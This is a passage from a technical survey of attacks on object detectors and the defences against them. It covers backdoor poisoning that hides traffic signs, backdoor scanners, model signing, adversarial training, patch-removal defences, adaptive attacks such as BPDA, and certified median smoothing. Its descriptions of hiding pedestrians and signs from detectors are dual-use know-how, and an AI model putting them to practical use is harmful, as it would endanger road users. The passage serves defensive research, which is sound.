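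Their own attack assumes a stronger attacker who controls training, such as a dishonest cloud service. This attacker poisons half of the images and adds a penalty to the loss for every predicted box that overlaps an object with a trigger and still favours its true class. If z is the detector's raw score for that class and τ a threshold, the penalty is

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is 0.007 when z is 5 below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 5.0 when z is 5 above it. Training therefore pushes the true class below the threshold, and the ordinary loss steers the detector towards the attacker's label or towards reporting nothing.

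The table shows how well this attack hid traffic signs, compared with data poisoning that only deletes the labels of signs with triggers. The team digitally pasted a blue square into images as the trigger. They also tested the detectors on existing photographs of real signs with a physical trigger.

| Detector | mAP without a backdoor | BadDet+: mAP | Pasted trigger | Real trigger | Deleted labels only: mAP | Pasted trigger | Real trigger |
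|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 58.5 | 56.4 | 94% | 60% | 55.3 | 59% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 54.0 | 95% | 62% | 50.4 | 4% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 59.3 | 53.2 | 98% | 85% | 56.3 | 94% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 60.9 | 57.2 | 93% | 66% | 54.9 | 65% | 36% |

These rates include signs that the detector would have missed anyway, but the 0.5% for Faster R-CNN suggests that such misses are rare in the photographs. The test scored single images, so it doesn't show whether a car would keep missing a sign as it approached. *DETOUR*, a backdoor attack published in 2026, also requires a practical trigger to work from several fields of view and at any position.

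Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is unreliable against detectors. This fits Faster R-CNN but is too strong for DINO, which missed 70% of the real signs after an attack that changed only the training data. DINO's resistance to transferred pixel attacks evidently did not protect it from this attack.

### Why backdoors are harder to find in detectors

A defender can look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger. For an image classifier, the defender uses gradients to search, for each class, for a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model is suspect. For a detector, the defender also has to guess which kind of object the trigger affects, where the trigger sits and which of thousands of candidate boxes it changes. COCO's 80 classes give 6,320 ordered pairs of true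 and false labels, even before the defender considers trigger locations and boxes.

This search is slow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners built for classifiers took 50 hours on average to check one detector. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for detectors, takes a few hundred seconds. It first picks the most suspicious-looking pairs of classes, then optimizes a trigger against all candidate boxes for a few steps and continues only with the boxes that respond strongly. It also restricts the trigger to polygons, since an attacker can stick a patch on an object but cannot easily recolour a whole street.

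The reconstructed pattern may be an ordinary adversarial patch. Such patches can succeed more than 50% of the time on untampered detectors, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger often reaches only 50 to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also compares the confidence of individual boxes. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that arise without an attacker. These come from shortcuts in the training data, such as associating cows with grass. A scanner that flags one has found a real weakness, but not evidence of tampering.

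A second approach is to inspect the weights for statistical traces of tampering, which is fast because it needs no images. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applied logistic regression to the weights of both classifiers and detectors. The approach works best with a reference set of similar models known to be clean or tampered with, which the buyer of a single detector may not have. The traces are also harder to distinguish in large networks.

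Defenders can instead examine how a model reacts to particular images. A check for classifiers called STRIP blends other pictures into the input. If the prediction hardly changes, a trigger may be determining it. When Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to detectors by averaging over all the boxes in an image, it missed at least 30% of poisoned images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Their own method, which tests each box separately, missed 4 to 8% for three of the four attack types at about the same false alarm rate. Averaging over the whole image evidently dilutes the effect of a trigger on one object.

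Filtering the training data would stop poisoning earlier, but one missing label in an image with several objects looks like an annotator's oversight. An attack called Align doesn't even change the labels. The attacker pastes triggers into the background, so the detector learns to associate them with the absence of an object. Dunnett and colleagues found that Align hid 32 to 38% of objects on COCO. Varying the trigger's size raised this to 55 to 80%, but cut DINO's mAP from 50.4 to 38.5.

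### What TrojAI found

TrojAI was a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA began in 2020. Teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some with backdoors. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a scanner rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In August 2022, ten teams produced 70 scanners that met the programme's threshold on a set of 144 object detectors, with an average AUC of 0.91. In February 2023, on 185 detectors, only one team met it. Its best scanner, based on ODSCAN, reached 0.926, while the next two teams averaged 0.76 and 0.72. The first round used two detector designs and one image collection, and the second used a wider range of both. Much of the earlier success therefore seems to have depended on how similar the models were.

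Across 594 detectors from the two rounds, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from classifiers. About half of these detectors had backdoors, probably a far higher share than among the models companies download. Suppose 1 in 100 downloaded detectors has a backdoor, and the scanner is right 94% of the time on both tampered and clean detectors. Out of 10,000 detectors, it would flag 94 of the 100 tampered ones and 594 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. Such a scanner is useful for deciding which models to examine further, but an alarm is weak evidence of a backdoor, and a model that passes may still have one.

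Removing a backdoor is no easier than finding one. Reese and colleagues describe removing one completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained their backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, the trigger still hid more than 40% of signs in most cases. In a 2024 benchmark, Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 removal methods for image classifiers in 122,236 experiments. Most newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones.

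### Attackers who know the scanner

TrojAI's testers made some triggers harder to reconstruct, for instance by adding textures. A real attacker could go further and keep retraining a detector until a published scanner no longer flags it. GRASP, an attack from the programme, changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that a gradient search no longer finds it. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes attacks on classifiers that hide the trigger among the features of the original object, so an imprecise search reconstructs those features instead.

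Some defenses are designed for such attackers. *Isolate Trigger* reports detection accuracies of 96 to 99% over six combinations of attack and dataset, but these results are for classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, so they are weak evidence about object detectors. Adaptive attacks blur the overall boundary between clean and poisoned inputs, so *TED-LaST* (2025) looks inside the network for small deviations within each class. It reports that this method also withstands attacks strengthened against it.

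Defences for object detectors can fail when only the attacker's goal changes. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested existing defences, including ODSCAN, on attacks in which one trigger affects every object in the scene, and none worked well. It proposes examining the candidate boxes before NMS removes most of them. Attackers can also build a backdoor into the network's structure instead of its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys these backdoors, some of which change the output too little for current searches to detect.

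### What a signature covers

Provenance, the evidence of where a model came from and who could have changed it, is a separate reason to trust a model and requires no search for triggers. The usual tool is a cryptographic signature. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, the publisher computes a hash of the model, a short digest that changes if the contents change, and signs it. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. A specification from the Open Source Security Foundation applies this method to all the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), customers still have to arrange the check themselves when they deploy a model.

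A valid signature shows that the signed files have not changed since the key holder signed them, but it doesn't cover anything else that affects the output. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights. An attacker could then hide most pedestrians by raising a detector's confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.99 in an unsigned settings file, and the signature on the weights would remain valid. Signing the whole bundle prevents this. If a model is compressed after signing, as engineers often do to fit a detector onto a car's computer, the file that runs is not the one that was signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem for language models.

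Suppose there are no such gaps. A company trains DINO on a public collection of street photographs in which someone has pasted blue squares onto signs and deleted those signs' labels. The company measures an mAP of 56, which looks normal, and signs every file. The customer verifies the signature and installs exactly the model that the company tested, including the backdoor. If the poisoning works as well as it did for Dunnett and colleagues, this detector will overlook about 70% of real signs with a blue square on them. Verifying the signature would catch a model swapped on its way to the customer, but not a backdoor planted before the company signed.

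Records from earlier stages can exclude more attackers. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes two kinds: build records, which document where and from what source a piece of software was built, and bills of materials, which list its components. If trustworthy records show that the company trained the detector itself with an ordinary loss, they rule out an attack like BadDet+ but not data poisoning. That would remove most of the danger measured in the traffic-sign test for Faster R-CNN, but much less for DINO. Listing the public collection does not show that its images are sound, but if someone later discovers the blue squares, the list shows which detectors the company has to withdraw.

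## Defences tested by attack

The evidence for an empirical defence is that it withstood the attacks tried against it. Anyone who relies on it assumes that it will stop other attacks too. Generalising from past tests in this way works fairly well for bad weather, but not for an attacker, who can adapt to the defence.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. For example, a defence called LGS looks for regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many adversarial patches, and smooths them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that an attacker can bypass LGS by also rewarding smoothness when optimizing the patch. Many attackers already do this to make their patches survive printing.

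A non-adaptive test uses attacks built against the undefended detector. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) calls the attacker in such a test weaker but more realistic. That description is reasonable for someone who downloads a ready-made pattern and prints it on a shirt, but less so for an attacker with some skill and a few weeks to work, because researchers publish the code of many defences. A good non-adaptive result is therefore evidence only about attackers who don't know about the defence.

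### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches a detector with attacked images. In the notation used for pixel attacks, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, and E is the average over the training images. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on a clean image and 4.0 under the worst perturbation, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first set, whereas adversarial training favours the second despite its higher loss on the clean image. This is why adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on clean images somewhat.

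Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large detector, so training uses the worst perturbation that an attack finds. Training also has to repeat the attack as the weights change, because a perturbation that fools the detector with its old weights may not fool it with the new ones.

Winter and colleagues used a simpler version. They attacked a set of training images with the methods from their benchmark, then trained YOLOv3 on those images for 50 more rounds. The table shows the mAP of the resulting detectors. "Strongest EBAD" is the mislabelling attack EBAD with a budget of 50 levels, which visibly distorts the image.

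| Further training on | Clean images | OSFD | Strongest EBAD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 63.9 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| Strongest EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strongest EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 67.4 |

Training on OSFD raised mAP against OSFD from 6.6 to 69.1 and lowered clean mAP by only 2.3 points. Protection against other attacks was uneven. The OSFD-trained detector was still fairly weak against the strongest EBAD setting, but replacing a quarter of its training images with EBAD images raised its mAP in that setting from 53.5 to 64.8 and barely lowered its other scores. Winter and colleagues explain that the two attacks complement each other because EBAD changes labels, while OSFD disrupts both labels and boxes.

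They also recommend attacking all the training images rather than mixing in clean ones. The evidence for this is strong with the attack CAA, where reducing the share of attacked images from 100% to 25% lowered mAP against OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0 and raised clean mAP by only two points. The evidence is weaker with OSFD, where attacking a quarter of the images already gave an mAP of 64.1 against OSFD and 74.1 on clean images. Clean mAP was lowest, at 71.8, when half the images were attacked, so differences of a point or two in these results may be chance.

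Faster R-CNN benefited similarly but lost more accuracy on clean images. Training on OSFD raised its mAP against OSFD from 3.4 to 67.4 but lowered its clean mAP from 79.3 to 74.5.

These results appear to come from non-adaptive tests. Winter and colleagues write that they tested the trained detectors against the same set of attacks as before, and they report no attack rebuilt against a trained detector. The detector trained on the strongest EBAD images had an mAP of 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked with the mildest EBAD setting. The higher score on attacked images also suggests that the attack was not built against that detector. The 69.1 is therefore good evidence that the trained YOLOv3 resists images made to fool the original YOLOv3, but little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has the new weights.

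*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tests adversarial training against an attacker who adapts to it. The experiments optimize a patch against YOLOv10, train the detector to resist it, optimize a new patch against the trained detector, and repeat the cycle. Patches from later rounds did more damage than first-round patches. Detectors from later rounds were also more robust than earlier ones, but each recovered only part of its normal performance against patches from a round beyond its own training.

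### Training against patches and clothing

Ordinary adversarial training limits pixel changes to a small ε, which is too small to represent the patterned clothes someone might wear. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapted the method to printed patches and to adversarial textures, which cover most of a garment. For each object in a training image, PBCAT chooses a random square inside the object's box and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It selects the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the loss most, and lets pixel values there change by up to 64 levels. It then adds noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.

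The method saves time by using each gradient computation twice, once to update the weights and once to update the perturbation. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that uses only faint noise.

Li and colleagues then attacked each trained detector with full knowledge of its weights. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) in detecting people. The first attack is the printed square that Thys and colleagues introduced in 2019, and the other two are clothing patterns shown on a computer-generated person.

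| Training | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only (earlier method) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help even against a square patch, while training on noise alone helped against all three attacks. This is surprising because a patch attacker and a small-ε attacker face almost opposite limits. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps the detector from overfitting to patches. Making the training patches larger did not solve the problem either. They suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from it.

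The score on unattacked photographs of people fell only from 96.2 to 95.4, but the benefits were less consistent on other detectors. On FCOS, PBCAT raised AP against the 2019 patch only from 53.9 to 58.0. On DN-DETR, a DETR variant, AP under AdvTexture reached only 16.8. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because PBCAT needs an adversarially trained backbone, and none was available for YOLO models.

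The physical evidence is more limited. Li and colleagues ran the trained Faster R-CNN on four videos of people in adversarial clothing and report that it detected the people in most frames. The videos came from the makers of the two clothing attacks, who had not designed the clothes to fool this detector. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually weaken when printed. This is reasonable for a defence that changes only the detector's weights, but a defence that processes the image first can also perform worse on images from a real camera.

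### Limiting how fast the output can change

A detector can also be built to react less to small changes. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, published in July, did this with the older detector SSD. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

for every image x and change δ. The constant limits how much the network can amplify a change. For a chain of layers, it is at most the product of the layers' own constants. Ten layers that can each double a change could amplify it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot amplify it at all. LipSSD forces nearly every layer that leads to the class scores to have a constant of 1. The exception is one pooling layer with a constant of 3. The final layers that predict box coordinates have no limit, because it is unclear how well such constrained networks can learn to predict coordinates.

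The loss of accuracy on clean images depends heavily on the task. On KITTI, a collection of driving images, LipSSD's clean mAP was 76.8, compared with 79.8 for ordinary SSD. A hiding attack with an L2 budget of 1 reduced LipSSD's mAP to 75.9 and SSD's to 32.7. On the more varied photographs of Pascal VOC, LipSSD's clean mAP was 56.6, compared with 78.7 for SSD, a loss that would be hard to accept in most products. There, a hiding attack with a budget of 3 reduced LipSSD's mAP to 37.4 and SSD's to 2.2.

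These attacks had full access to the constrained detector, so the test is stricter than the one on YOLOv3, but the attack budgets are small. Colour values run from 0 to 1 and the KITTI images measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each colour value by only about a seventh of a level on the 0-to-255 scale. Changing every value by 8 levels, a common limit in tests of pixel attacks, would take a budget of about 56. The results also do not cover patches, because a budget of 1 is just enough to change a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum.

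Lébé and colleagues also combined the idea with adversarial training, using SLipSSD, a variant with looser limits and higher accuracy on clean images. They trained SLipSSD and ordinary SSD on the same two attacks. SLipSSD did slightly worse than SSD against those two attacks but better against four others. The gain was largest against a mislabelling attack (53.7 mAP, compared with 38.4 for SSD) and smallest against the hiding attack (34.7, compared with 33.1).

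### Finding and removing patches

Adversarial training requires retraining the detector. A patch-removal defence instead cleans the image before the detector receives it, so an operator can add the defence to an existing system. The main types differ in how they find the patch.

One type of defence uses a second network trained to recognise patches. SAC marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, completes the shape and fills it with black. NAPGuard draws boxes around patches, as a detector does around people. How well both work depends on the patches in their training data. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAC found every patch of the noisy kind it was trained on, but almost none of the natural-looking patches in five of six sets.

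Another type of defence looks for traits that patches tend to share. LGS looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, while Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector. These methods can confuse a patch with a busy background.

PAD, which Zheng and colleagues classify with SAC, combines known traits of patches with a general-purpose segmentation network not trained on patches. It first measures how much information each small window of the image shares with its neighbours, since a patch is usually unrelated to what surrounds it. It then recompresses the image as a JPEG at several quality settings. A pasted patch often has a different compression history from the rest of the image, so its pixels change by a different amount. PAD adds the two heat maps, keeps the hottest fifth and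 removes scattered specks. The segmentation network, Segment Anything, outlines every region in the image, and PAD blacks out any region if the remaining hot area covers more than half of it.

Generative defences use a model of what normal images look like. NutNet divides the image into blocks and rejects those that a network trained on clean images cannot reproduce well. DIFFender and *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) both use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *DisPatch* covers the image with a chessboard mask and has the diffusion model redraw the masked squares from the visible ones, then repeats this with the opposite squares masked. It sorts all pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and replaces the group that changed more with the redrawn version.

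Ma and colleagues report that DisPatch achieved an overall mAP of 89.3 against hiding attacks, the best of the defences they compared. They argue that replacing harmless regions does no damage because the new content looks normal. But DisPatch always sorts regions into two groups and replaces one of them, so it redraws part of every image, including those without a patch. They also say that the fully redrawn image is unsuitable for detection because redrawing can affect real objects. Redrawing might also alter a small, distant pedestrian sorted into the wrong group.

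### A comparison of eleven defences

Developers of these defences usually chose their own attacks, images and settings, which made the results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under common conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They produced 94 kinds of patch, each optimized with full knowledge of a detector, and pasted them into photographs to make 94,000 images. The table shows nine of the defences, omitting DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, which offer mathematical guarantees. The second column is the mean AP for people under hiding attacks, and the third is the lowest AP for any combination of detector and attack.

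| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The first three have nearly equal averages, but an attacker can choose the patch, so the last column matters more for security. NutNet clearly does best in that column, and it is fast, at 71 milliseconds per image. PAD takes about 30 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres, but it could still help an investigator examine stored footage.

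How accurately a defence found patches was a poor guide to how well it restored the detection of people. Against the 2019 patch, the areas that NAPGuard marked overlapped the true patches with an IoU of 65%, and NutNet's with 21%, yet AP for people was nearly the same, at 74 with NAPGuard and 72 with NutNet. A defence needs only to disrupt enough of the pattern for the detector to work again, and a perfect outline doesn't help if the blacked-out area hides most of the person. Larger patches were easier to find, but detection after their removal was worse. A buyer who relies on patch-finding scores may therefore choose the wrong defence.

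Natural-looking patches evaded most of the defences. For a patch from the GNAP attack, AP was 73.48 without a defence and 73.47 with SAC. DIFFender lowered AP to 67.5, while PAD and NutNet raised it to 83 and 81. Zheng and colleagues argue that these patches are hard to find because they differ statistically from the patches used to train the defences, not, as is usually thought, because they lack fine high-contrast detail. Retraining SAC on a more varied collection of patches supports this, raising its AP from 4 to 71 on a clothing pattern absent from the new training data.

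A patch that evades a defence may still hide a person poorly, however. GNAP patches are weak even against an undefended detector. With SAC in place, AP was lower for the garish 2019 patch (52) than for the GNAP patch that SAC failed to find (73), so an attacker who only wants to avoid detection may still do better with the garish one.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at 3, 6 and 9 metres. Defences that did well in the digital tests generally did well against the printed patches too, but many of them overtook PAD. It found the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches and black them out. PAD's design probably explains this. It keeps the hottest fifth of every heat map, whether or not the image contains a patch, and Segment Anything outlines a person as neatly as it outlines a patch. If the hot area covers more than half of a person's outline,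 PAD blacks out that person.

Jing and colleagues had found the opposite on 1,100 photographs of printed patches, where PAD did better than Jedi and SAC. They had selected photographs in which the attack worked relatively well, so a defence had more lost detections to restore and fewer correct ones to spoil.

Cao and colleagues found a further weakness when they tested PAD on four collections of high-resolution images, mostly of driving scenes, in which people appear small. Adding PAD increased the share of images in which the attack hid at least one person on two collections, from 38% to 51% and from 43% to 48%, and reduced it on the other two, from 60% to 57% and from 54% to 48%. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians. NAPGuard's score for finding patches fell from 99 on INRIA to between 43 and 58 on these collections.

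### When the attacker knows about the patch remover

None of the scores in the benchmark's main table involve an attacker who knows about the defence. Li and colleagues tested ten defences against such an attacker. None of the ten uses adversarial training, and all protect the same Faster R-CNN. These are the results for the four that also appear in the benchmark's leading or best-known groups, with PBCAT for comparison.

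| Defence | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The adapted 2019 patch did more damage to a detector defended by LGS than the ordinary version did to an undefended detector, which had an AP of 37.3. None of the ten defences kept AP above 6 against either clothing pattern. Patch removal is poorly suited to such patterns because blacking out a person's clothes removes most of the person from the image.

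Zheng and colleagues ran their own adaptive attacks, with partly different results. SAC was easy to bypass, as expected from its training data. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, although it had done far better against attackers who did not know about the defence. Jedi and Zmask resisted the attacks relatively well. Zheng and colleagues reason that an attacker who lowers a patch's entropy to get past Jedi also makes the patch weaker. Jedi's score of 64.4 against the adapted 2019 patch fits this explanation, but its scores against clothing show that the trade-off doesn't hold for every kind of pattern.

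Among the defences that work by finding patches, only PAD was largely unaffected by adaptive attacks. This could mean that hardly any pattern can both hide a person and get past PAD, or that such patterns exist but the attack could not find them. Zheng and colleagues mostly point to the difficulty of finding them. They write that the complexity of Segment Anything and PAD's reliance on semantic differences make it difficult to optimize gradients. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model, which complicates the attacker's search.

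PAD's steps would cause the same difficulty. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. Thresholding the heat map and deciding whether a region is more than half covered have the same effect. The attacker then can't use the gradient to find a good patch, even if one is close by.

Attackers have for years been able to get around this with a technique called BPDA. They run the real defence on the image but compute the gradient as if each blocking step were smooth. For example, if compression rounds 3.4 to 3, the attacker treats the number as unchanged, which gives a gradient of 1 instead of 0. If the defence is random, they can average the gradient over many runs. Attackers can also work without gradients. The query attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues needed a median of 1,079 queries per image on YOLOv5. At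 30 seconds per query, the same number would take PAD about nine hours on one machine. That delay would do little to stop an attacker, and a faster version of PAD would shorten it.

Two later attacks are relevant, but neither settles the question. *IAP* (2025) describes nearly invisible patches that got past all six patch defences tested, including SAC, Jedi and DIFFender. But the targets were image classifiers, PAD was not among the six (the similarly named Diff-PAD is a different defence), and such faint patterns may not survive being printed and photographed. Cao and colleagues' results are more relevant because they concern PAD and object detectors. Their patches needed no gradients through PAD and were not designed to defeat it, but they remained about as effective with PAD in place.

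Patterns that hide people despite PAD therefore exist, at least for small figures in high-resolution images. For people close to the camera, PAD may plausibly resist adaptive attacks, but the evidence is weak, since those attacks could equally have failed because PAD's gradients are hard to compute. A more convincing test would attack PAD with BPDA and with queries alone, and show that both attacks can defeat a deliberately weakened version of it. If both then failed against the full version, the cause would more likely be PAD's robustness than a weakness in the attacks.

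## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

When attacks on a defence such as PAD fail, a better attack might still succeed. A certified defence can rule this out for attacks within a stated threat model. It provides a certificate, which is a proof that no such attack can change a stated result for a given image and object. If x is the image and A(x) is the set of all images that the attacker could make from it, the result must hold for the detector's output on every image in A(x), including those that no known attack would produce.

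For example, A(x) might contain every image that differs from a street photograph only inside one square of 32 by 32 pixels. The certificate might guarantee that, for all of these images, the detector's output includes a box overlapping a particular pedestrian. It would not cover a square of 40 by 40 pixels, another pedestrian in the same photograph or the next frame of the video.

Researchers usually report certified recall, the share of real objects in a test set for which the proof succeeds. This is a lower limit on recall under the worst possible attack, while recall under known attacks is an upper limit. If the proof succeeds for 30 of the 100 pedestrians in a test set and the best known attack hides 20, the detector would find between 30 and 80 under the worst attack. A better attack may lower the 80, and a better proof may raise the 30, since pedestrians for whom the proof fails are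 not necessarily vulnerable.

Most certified defences for object detectors certify a procedure that runs the detector on many altered copies of the image and combines the outputs by a fixed rule. The proof concerns the combined output and does not depend on the network's weights, so the procedure works with any detector. If a company certifies the procedure but then installs the detector alone to save time, the certificate no longer applies. Other defences prove guarantees about the network itself by computing bounds layer by layer.

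### Adding noise and taking the median

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified defence for object detectors, median smoothing, which covers pixel attacks with a limited L2 norm. Let f(x) be one number in the detector's output, such as the left edge of a pedestrian's box. The defence adds random Gaussian noise G, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value and records f(x + G). It repeats this many times with fresh noise and reports the median of the recorded values. If five runs put the left edge at 212, 198, 203, 640 and 201 pixels, the median is 203, whereas the mean is 291 because of the single run at 640.

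An attacker then adds a change δ with an L2 norm of at most ε. The noisy copies are centred on the image, so the attack shifts their centre by at most ε. The bound on the median depends on how much such a shift can lower the probability of an event, such as the left edge being at or below some pixel q.

The worst case is an event that depends only on the noise in the direction of the attack. If it occurs exactly when the noise in that direction is at most aσ, its probability is Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a. Moving the cloud by ε towards the boundary lowers this probability to Φ(a − ε/σ). The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the same move cannot lower the probability of any other event further if that event starts with the same probability.

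Now choose q so that a share Φ(ε/σ) of the runs on the original image put the left edge at or below q. After the attack, this share is at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0), which is one half. At least half the runs on the attacked image therefore still put the edge at or below q, so the median cannot exceed q. The mirror image of this argument gives a lower limit. Together they give

Φ(−ε/σ) percentile of f(x + G) ≤ median of f(x + δ + G) ≤ Φ(ε/σ) percentile of f(x + G)

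Both limits are computed from the unattacked image. If ε = σ/2, they are the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles, because Φ(−0.5) = 0.309 and Φ(0.5) = 0.691. With 2,000 runs, these are roughly the 617th and 1,383rd values in the sorted list. If those values are 196 and 209 pixels, no attack within the budget can move the median left edge outside that range.

The percentiles can only be estimated from a finite number of runs, so Chiang and colleagues choose values slightly further out in the list, which bound the true percentiles with 99.999% confidence. The certificate therefore has a very small chance of being wrong.

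The limits are close together when the noisy runs agree. Averaging the runs would give a much weaker guarantee, because the bound for a mean depends on the full range of possible values. For an edge in the middle of an image 640 pixels wide, with ε = σ/2, that bound guarantees only a position between about 197 and 443 pixels, even if nearly all the runs agree. More noise lowers ε/σ and brings the percentiles closer together, but it makes the detector less accurate. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which applies median smoothing to forecasts of where people will walk, describes the same trade-off.

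### From edges to boxes

Applying the method to all four edges gives a range for each. A pedestrian's true box might run from 0 to 100 pixels across and from 0 to 200 pixels down, with each predicted edge certified to be within 10 pixels of the true one. Chiang and colleagues try all 16 combinations of the extreme positions and take the lowest IoU. In this example, the smallest box gives the lowest IoU. Its area is 80 × 180 = 14,400 square pixels, so the IoU is 14,400/20,000 = 0.72. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the box is certified as correct. If each edge could be 20 pixels off, the smallest box would have an IoU of 0.48 and the certificate would fail. The class label is treated as a fifth number, and its upper and lower limits must be identical.

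Matching boxes between runs is hard because the length and order of a detector's list can change, so the third box may be a pedestrian in one run and a car in the next. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by their position in a three-by-three grid, then sort each group by location, so a dog that appears in only some runs doesn't affect the limits for the cars. They also put a denoising network in front of the detector. The proof still holds because it treats the whole pipeline as one function.

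The defence was tested on 5,000 COCO images with 2,000 runs per image, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36. These values of σ and ε correspond to the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Certified AP is a lower limit on AP under any attack within the budget ε.

| Detector | Ordinary AP | AP with smoothing, no attack | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

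The certified figures are too low for practical use, and the threat model is narrow. With colour values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.36 spread evenly over a 640 by 480 photograph changes each value by about a tenth of a level on the 0-to-255 scale. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels, so detection depends heavily on the denoiser. Without it, YOLOv3's AP was 9.5 with no attack, and its certified AP was 0.4. The procedure also takes 2,000 times as long as the detector alone, so a detector that takes 10 milliseconds per image would take 20 seconds.

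The true worst case is probably better than 4.2. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector within the same budget, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they conclude that their bound is probably quite loose. But their attack estimated each gradient from just five noisy samples, so a more thorough attack might reduce recall further.

One strength of certified AP is that it accounts for phantoms. Chiang and colleagues calculate certified precision by dividing the number of certifiably correct boxes by the largest number of boxes that any allowed attack could produce, so the result already allows for attacks that flood the output with false boxes.

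### An alarm for unexplained objects

Median smoothing does not protect against stickers. Turning a black square of 32 by 32 pixels white is a change with an L2 norm of about 55, more than 150 times the budget of 0.36. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first guarantee against patches that hide objects.

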